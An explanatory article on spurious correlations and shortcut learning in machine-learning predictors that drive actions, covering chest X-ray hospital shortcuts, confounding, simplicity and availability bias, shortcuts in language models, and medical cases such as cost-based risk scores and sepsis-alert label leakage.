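# Spurious correlations in predictors that drive automated actions

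## Prediction, action and what makes a correlation spurious

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and an outcome that holds in a model's training data but fails under the conditions in which people use the model, or under the actions they use it to guide. It matters most when somebody acts on the model's output. A predictor is a model that turns a case's recorded features (the pixels of an X-ray, the entries on a loan form) into a score for an outcome. An action rule turns that score into an action by a person or a machine. Often the rule is a threshold, such as having a radiologist look first at every image that scores above 0.3.

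A core feature carries the signal the task is about. For pneumonia on a chest X-ray, that would be a cloudy patch in the lung. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. On an X-ray, it can be a marker in the corner of the image.

### The marker in the corner

The standard example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on images from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap was probably a real difference in how common pneumonia was, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable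 machines that staff bring to patients too unstable to travel. The labelling software probably widened the gap by counting a case as positive when a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with a fifth of the cases without pneumonia. When they tested the joint network on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUROC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

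A separate network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers drew attribution maps showing how much each part of an image contributed to this network's predictions. The corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side, stood out. Retellings often misattribute this finding to the pneumonia network. Cropping the corners would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

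*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is a better source of direct evidence that a disease classifier uses such markers. The researchers trained models in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly. They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. This is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change that removes or adds one feature and leaves the true answer unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On images from outside hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Few patients, if any, were probably harmed, because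 DeGrave judged clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

An early example of this pattern is Clever Hans, a horse famous for doing arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

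### What training minimises

Nobody instructs a network to use the hospital. Standard training searches for the function f with the lowest average loss on n training cases:

minimise (1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the features of case i and yᵢ is its recorded outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded outcome. Nothing in the formula represents how the outcome came about or distinguishes lung pixels from corner pixels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the function that minimises the log loss is P(Y given X), the frequency of the outcome Y among cases with features X, whatever those features are.

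The counts from Zech and colleagues show how much a model can gain this way. Across the NIH and Mount Sinai images, 10.3% carry a pneumonia label. A model that predicts this rate for every patient has an average log loss of about 0.33. Predicting the rate of each patient's own hospital instead cuts the loss by about a third, to about 0.22, without using any information from the lungs.

An experiment in the same study confirms that the network relies on the link between hospital and disease because it improves predictions at the hospitals used for training. The researchers drew several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Strengthening the link raised the trained network's score on the two hospitals but lowered it in Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the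 network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

Calibration, the other common measure of a predictor, does not protect against this problem. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so if it gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.342, about 342 of them have the disease. The rule that uses only the hospital is calibrated on the pooled images because it gives Mount Sinai's patients a score equal to Mount Sinai's disease rate. A model can also have a good AUROC but poor calibration. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. For collapsed lung, the final classifier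 had an AUROC of 0.839 but was badly overconfident.

None of this proves that a model must learn a shortcut. The objective allows shortcuts but doesn't require them. Where core features are also present, the model could in principle rely on them alone, and why networks so often use shortcuts anyway depends on the training process. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any finite training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one they get.

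### Seeing an action and taking it

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and crime. Ice cream sales would then help forecast crime, but closing ice cream shops would not prevent any.

Action rules run into this difficulty because they change what happens to a case. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the same X-ray score. Doctors gave some of them intensive treatment, and chose them partly by how ill they looked, which the image does not record. The counts are invented:

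| Condition | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (200 patients) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Mild (800 patients) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All (1,000 patients) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 95 of 750 (12.7%) |

Treated patients die less often than untreated patients in both of the upper rows, but more often in the bottom row, which makes treatment look harmful. Severity is the confounder, because severely ill patients are more likely to be treated and more likely to die.

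To ask what treatment would do, one needs the notion of an intervention, written do(a): setting an action from outside, as opposed to observing that somebody took it. If the hospital treated all 1,000 patients, the severe fifth would die at a rate of 30% and the rest at 5%, so P(Y given X, do(treat)) is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If it treated nobody, the same sum gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The treatment effect, the difference the action makes to the outcome compared with not acting, is therefore 8 percentage points fewer deaths. (The calculation assumes that severity is the only confounder and that somebody wrote it down. In real records both assumptions are often doubtful.)

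A predictor trained only on X-rays and outcomes estimates P(Y given X), which is 145 deaths in 1,000, or 14.5%. This forecast is good as long as doctors keep treating the same mixture of patients, because it is the death rate under their old habits. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to compare 10% with 18%, and more X-rays of the same kind would only make the 14.5% estimate more precise.

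### Four complaints under one word

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises from coincidence or a confounder rather than causation. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found four recurring reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm.

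The causal definition is the cleanest, but it excludes too many correlations that are useful for prediction. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a forecaster can use brightness to predict the tide reliably even though it doesn't cause the tide. A correlation produced by a causal link can also stop holding. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) consider a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, so A predicts C until somebody intervenes on B. If pneumonia kills by lowering blood oxygen, and a hospital keeps every patient's oxygen at a safe level, pneumonia stops predicting death there, even though there is no confounder.

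Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Their running example is a classifier that uses the water in the background to separate waterbirds from landbirds. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be irrelevant. The distinction can be subtler in medicine, where a lung mass is an excellent reason to suspect cancer but a poor reason to suspect a hernia. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for adding synthetic disease to real X-rays, reports that adding one condition to a clear scan shifted existing models' scores for all the other conditions tested.

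Generalisation can be measured, but only once someone specifies which data a predictor should generalise to. Bell and Wang note that every correlation breaks somewhere if all conceivable data count. Some shortcuts also hold across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so drains and collapsed lungs appear together everywhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that a network for detecting this condition reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap was much smaller in MedCLIP (0.840 against 0.812). A detector that relies on drains might pass its test at many hospitals and still, as Zech and colleagues warn, miss the patient in the emergency department who has no drain because nobody has treated the lung yet.

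Likeness to human judgement is an odd standard when the aim is to improve on human judgement or avoid its prejudices. A résumé screener that faithfully imitates recruiters will also imitate their biases, so it can meet this standard but fail the test of harm. A true correlation can also cause harm. For example, online abuse often mentions minority groups, and a toxicity filter that learns this will penalise members of those groups for describing themselves.

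Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness lies largely in the developer's intentions. That seems right about how researchers talk, but when a predictor drives actions, its use is a firmer basis for judging spuriousness. The definition at the start therefore calls a feature spurious for a given use if its link with the outcome breaks under the conditions or actions that use involves. For example, a chest drain is a helpful clue for counting past cases of collapsed lung in an archive but a dangerous shortcut for deciding whom to treat next, even if the network and its weights are identical.

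Steinmann and colleagues also sort spurious correlations by origin, and the distinction matters for any remedy. Some are world-induced: waterbirds do live near water, and portable X-ray machines do go to sicker patients. Others are sampling-induced, products of how somebody assembled the data, as when the COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another. Better collection can remove the second kind, while a larger and more faithful sample will reproduce the first. Their taxonomy groups the methods for finding shortcuts into four families, which examine a model's performance, perturb its inputs, inspect explanations of its predictions, or analyse causes. The methods for removing them work on the dataset, on the model, or at the moment of prediction. (They also recommend keeping "confounder" for a common cause, since many machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut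 itself.)

### Where the harm enters

A hospital group might use a pneumonia predictor to decide which X-rays a radiologist sees first. During training, the model can learn the signature of portable machines along with the signs of disease. This makes some scores wrong, but it harms patients only when the hospital acts on the scores. Portable images that pass the threshold then move to the front of the queue, while a walk-in patient with a faint but real pneumonia waits. The order of the queue also affects the hospital's records. Patients at the front get more attention and more follow-up scans, so doctors record more of their pneumonias, while some of the walk-in cases are never recorded. If engineers retrain the model on those records, they will find a stronger link between portable machines and pneumonia than before, partly because of how the model ordered the queue. This is a feedback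 loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Testing the retrained model on data from the same records would make it look like an improvement.

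## Why training settles on shortcuts

Networks learn shortcuts so often because of how training works. Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent, which starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss on a batch of cases. When several features predict the label, learning some of them lowers the loss sooner than learning others.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions, even in a network that could represent complicated ones. Researchers first saw it as a benefit, because it helps explain why huge networks generalise instead of memorising their training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore useful features. Each training image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten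 1 above a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. All four of the standard image networks trained on these images relied only on the digit. Randomising the photographs made no difference to the output, while randomising the digits reduced performance to chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

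The digit was at least the slightly better guide there, but in an experiment by Shah and colleagues the complex features predicted best. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. Their generated data had one feature that needed a single piece and was right 95% of the time, and many features that needed six pieces and were always right. The networks got 94% to 95% of new cases right, and fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training cases, so they had presumably memorised most of the cases where the simple feature was wrong. Without that feature in the data, the same networks reached 100% on new cases.

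In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three quite different architectures on images of plain shapes in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the class perfectly. When tested on images where these cues disagreed, all three relied on colour. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally informative, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though these preferences were less pronounced.

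The researchers estimated how complex each cue was by looking for the smallest network that could learn it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Their explanation is that far more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complex one, so a search from a random start is more likely to end at a simple one. When they disturbed the weights of a network that relied on shape or orientation and retrained it, it tended to shift towards colour.

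### Availability and predictivity

The number of pieces in a decision boundary does not explain why the water behind a bird would be easier to learn than the bird. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work often confused. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

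They built artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Every case has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, each drawn from a bell curve centred on the label's side of zero. A feature's predictivity is the chance that its sign matches the label. The researchers fixed this at 90% for the core feature and set the shortcut somewhere between 50% and 90%. The network receives a mixture of the two, spread over 100 input values:

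x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s amplifies the shortcut without making it more accurate. Each network trained on 3,200 cases. Because the two features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would give the shortcut some weight, so the researchers computed that classifier and counted only a network's additional reliance on the shortcut as bias.

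When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate than the core feature. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature produced a clear bias. The bias grew as the researchers added layers and was much weaker in networks with only linear units.

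Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's predictivity trades off against its amplitude in a wide two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input). The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α · μ, where α is the feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of the class centres from zero, which rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a shortcut with 85% predictivity overtakes a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's amplitude is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

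In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, and ResNet-18, a standard network, relied on the circle when it was larger, even if it was less predictive. The network was also trained on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much faster than the optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. The hospital signature in the pneumonia X-rays was also highly available because it filled most of the image, while a patch of pneumonia may occupy only a small part.

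### How an early lead becomes permanent

A feature that gets learned first need not dominate for ever. To see why it often does, it helps to follow the training error over time. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard approximation for very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one case changes the prediction for another. Under squared-error loss, the training error splits into separate patterns that shrink independently:

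errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) · e^(−η · λᵢ · t)

The error on each pattern shrinks exponentially with training time, at a rate proportional to the learning rate and to a number called the pattern's eigenvalue. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the core feature's, the core feature's error has shrunk by only about 21% when the shortcut's has shrunk by 90%. In the setting that Lim and colleagues analyse, the largest eigenvalues belong to features shared by most of the training cases, such as the water behind 95% of the waterbirds.

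Under the log loss, each case pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome. A positive case that the network scores at 0.5 has a gap of 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised its score to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the case pushes a fiftieth as hard. Most of the training set then contributes little to learning the core feature. The remaining push comes from the minority of cases where the shortcut fails, and a large network can memorise those. For this reason, methods that retrain a model to drop a shortcut often give such cases extra weight. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same process in language models, where recognising a familiar phrase is enough to lower the loss on the next word, even if the model has learned nothing about the meaning.

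Training for longer does not necessarily correct the imbalance. Lim and colleagues derive the weight that a linear network finally gives to the feature of cluster k, when the clusters of cases point in unrelated directions:

w_k = π_k · m_k / (V + π_k · m_k²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the cases, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average scatter within clusters. For a shortcut cluster with 45% of the cases and a cluster of exceptions with 5%, both with m = 1, the final weights are 0.47 and 0.09 if V is 0.5, but both are 1 if V is zero. Cluster size therefore affects the weights after training has converged only if there is scatter within the clusters.

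I think this result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias, because the two concern different quantities. Hermann and colleagues varied loudness, which a linear network can cancel with a smaller weight, and measured reliance beyond the statistical optimum. Lim and colleagues show that even the best linear fit to unbalanced data leans towards the majority.

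Using a larger network does not guarantee that training will avoid shortcuts either. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, the neurons that matter line up along a few directions, and widening the network does not add more directions. The paper also shows that this simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training for one family of datasets, in which the label depends on how two inputs combine. Its experiments with paired digits and photographs suggest that a network stopped midway through training may adapt better to new tasks.

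### Shortcuts as compression

How much data it takes to move a network off a shortcut is the subject of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a model first and then spell out whatever the model leaves uncertain, at a total cost of

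bits to describe the model + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The second term is the log loss in bits, summed over the examples. The sender transmits the model only once, but the summed loss grows with every example. The hypothesis is that trained networks end up near the model with the lowest total. To measure how many bits it takes to describe a model, Marty and colleagues add up the excess loss that a network incurs while it is still learning a feature. By this measure, a "simple" feature is one that a network learns from few examples.

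An invented case shows how the balance shifts. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, and the model assigns 90% probability to its answer. Each label then costs 0.152 bits when the shortcut is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.469 bits on average. A core feature that is right 98% of the time costs 0.141 bits per label by the same sum. Let the shortcut take 200 bits to describe and the core feature 1,200:

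| Training examples | Total bits with the shortcut | Total bits with the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 1,341 |
| 3,050 | 1,630 | 1,631 |
| 10,000 | 4,890 | 2,614 |

The core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.328 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description only above about 3,050 examples. If the shortcut were right 97% of the time, the saving would shrink to 0.053 bits per example and the threshold would rise to about 18,900. If the shortcut were right 98% of the time, as often as the core feature, there would be no saving, and the total description using the core feature would stay 1,000 bits longer however many examples were added. The COVID-19 detectors were in this situation, and more images from the same two collections would have confirmed the shortcut. The core feature can give the shorter total description only if the shortcut does worse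 than the core feature on the training data.

More training data can also do harm. A cue may be complicated to learn and very accurate in the training data, but worthless elsewhere. With few examples, the cue improves predictions too little to outweigh its added complexity, so the network relies on a simpler and more robust feature. With many examples, the improvement is large enough that the network learns the cue. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can guard against this.

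The invented case also has an upper limit of this kind. Above 3,050 examples, the core feature takes fewer total bits than the shortcut, but a model that uses both is more accurate still. If the two features err independently, encoding the labels with both takes 0.093 bits per label, and if their description lengths add up, the combination takes the fewest total bits above about 4,100 examples. The core feature would be used alone only between those two sizes.

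Marty and colleagues tested both regimes by training small networks to separate coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the first test, the digit's shape always matched the label and colour matched it 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and switched to shape when it was larger. In the second test, shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour predicted the label perfectly within each of two groups of images, but its meaning reversed between the groups, and the only clue to an image's group was a column of pixels holding one of 100 arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes, then switched to the pixel patterns once they had enough examples to memorise them. Across all the variations, the theory's predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones.

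That is a strong result for a theory of this kind, although each candidate model used only one type of feature. Real networks blended features near the switching points, and features are much harder to distinguish from one another in ordinary photographs or text.

### Large pretrained models

All these theories come from work on small networks that learn one label from scratch. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Its developers then post-train it on examples of the behaviour they want. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes robust features easier to learn, because the network already contains much of what they require. But it presumably makes many shortcuts easier to learn too. Checking which effect is larger would require training networks from scratch many times, and the researchers kept to small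 images because of the computation this takes.

It is also unclear whether simplicity is the right explanation at this scale. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single words and of adjacent pairs very early. It also raises the possibility that models actually favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns merely happen to be frequent. Lim and colleagues' result about cluster size fits that reading. The difference matters in practice because developers can change how often a pattern occurs in their data more easily than how simple it is.

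Evidence from models that link images and text points towards data rather than size. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models without further training. They looked at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where a model does worst. Their hardest test asked for a car's type when both the background and a nearby object could mislead:

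| Rank correlation with | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Worst-group accuracy, one misleading feature | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Worst-group accuracy, two misleading features | 0.05 | 0.41 |

When models differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on the cars, though individual results varied widely. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to the filtering alone, but the averages also mix different architectures.

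The most controlled test in language models comes from Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements in which each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, always had its own grammatical pattern. The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. The drop was about as large at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. In the usual pattern, accuracy stayed at 90% or more when antonyms replaced key words, but fell to 24% or less with random words in the same grammatical roles, so grammar alone cannot explain the answers. Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in GPT-4o on sentiment questions, but could not confirm that it had trained on the templates they used.

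A model can learn a shortcut with little change in its ordinary accuracy. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports an experiment on a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The training set was altered so that option C was the correct answer to 75% of the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the validation questions fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%.

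Such patterns can arise without anyone planting them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports them in leading models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers built a program that searches for prompts that trigger a chosen kind of failure. For unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the outputs it collected from Haiku 4.5 were failures, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.5. Because the program deliberately searched for failures, they are presumably much rarer in everyday use. Still, most kinds of failure recurred in tens of percent of samples after the researchers reworded the prompts.

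Murray and colleagues trace the problem to how developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, formal wording predicts "write code" as well as an actual request for code does, much as both features are right 98% of the time in the invented case. More examples from the same collection cannot show the model which of the two cues is the intended one. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace a failure to a specific pattern in that data.

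Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, several, including Claude Opus 4, relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Others showed no clear trend, and one improved.

Some shortcuts probably come from pretraining. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested whether a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could extract patients' drug use from clinical notes. The model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that recorded drinking and 29% of those that did not. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the first rate to 48%. If a hospital saved such answers in its patient records, a predictor trained on those records would learn from the model's guesses as if they were facts about the patients.

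## Data that record earlier human decisions

Most of a patient's file reflects decisions people made. A blood test result is there because a doctor ordered the test. Whether the patient survived depends partly on the treatment that staff chose, and the bill reflects the care they gave. A predictor trained on such records learns about these decisions along with the illness. The decisions can affect the outcomes it learns from, a label that stands in for what its users care about, or its inputs.

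### Outcomes that include the treatment

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

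Suppose that pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients in intensive care and 25% of those at home, and that doctors send 90% of asthma patients to intensive care. The records then show a death rate among asthma patients of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, which is below the actual rate of 10.9% among all 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets. A predictor that assigns asthma patients a 7% risk is accurate, but a rule that sends them home because of that prediction exposes them to a 25% risk.

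The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Its AUROC on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The researchers knew several ways to correct what the network had learned about asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern for asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

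Caruana and colleagues later used data on the 14,199 patients to train a model that shows each feature's contribution as a graph. It reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. It again rated asthma patients as low-risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

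Repairing such a model involves guesswork. Deleting the asthma term gives an asthma patient the same predicted risk as a similar patient without asthma, which is probably still too low. If the asthma feature is removed before training, a model could still partly infer asthma from recorded wheezing. Doctors deciding on treatment need the repaired model, but *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care.

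### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so they use predictors to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used predictor in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The predictor's inputs came from one year's insurance claims and excluded race, and its label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the health system asked their doctors to consider them for the programme.

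The predictor forecast spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other health measurements than White patients with the same score.

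Both findings can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, lower trust in the health system, and obstacles such as transport and work. Someone who was ill but received little care therefore looked healthy in the training data. Neither checking the predictor against its own label nor adding more claims data could reveal this.

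Spending is still a tempting label for health need. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that it is "a very efficient way to summarize" need and that many datasets already contain it. Other algorithms also still use it. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) describes how the American government adjusts its payments to private Medicare plans for differences in expected costs. Cost is closer to the purpose of those payments, but a group that has received too little care can still look cheap to insure.

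To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same data and changed only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions predictor was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost predictor.

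A more widely quoted figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumes that the health system knows how ill each patient will be, so the increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

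Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Even the better label depends on earlier decisions, because a chronic condition is recorded only after someone diagnoses it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, in which case the true difference in health would be larger than the measured one.

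### Inputs that record suspicion

The inputs in the pneumonia data also recorded human decisions. One feature was blood urea nitrogen, a blood measurement that can reveal kidney damage. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. A zero is therefore useful information after a doctor has examined the patient, but in a system that scores patients on arrival, it would mean only that no doctor had examined them yet.

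The best-studied case of this problem is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful before staff begin treatment. Epic Systems sells medical record software that serves 54% of American patients, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics.

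Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The orders enter the record, and by 10:20 the score has risen. At 11:00 the patient's measurements meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who uses all scores from before 11:00 will credit the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the inputs contain information about the outcome that will not be available when users need the prediction.

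Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers gave each stay the highest score the model produced before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. In their results, sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged at the hospital's alert threshold, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

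| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Before doctors had reacted, when a warning could still have made a difference, ranking patients by score was no better than ranking them at random. Doctors also learned essentially nothing from an alert, since about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis (the positive predictive value), compared with 4.9% of all patients.

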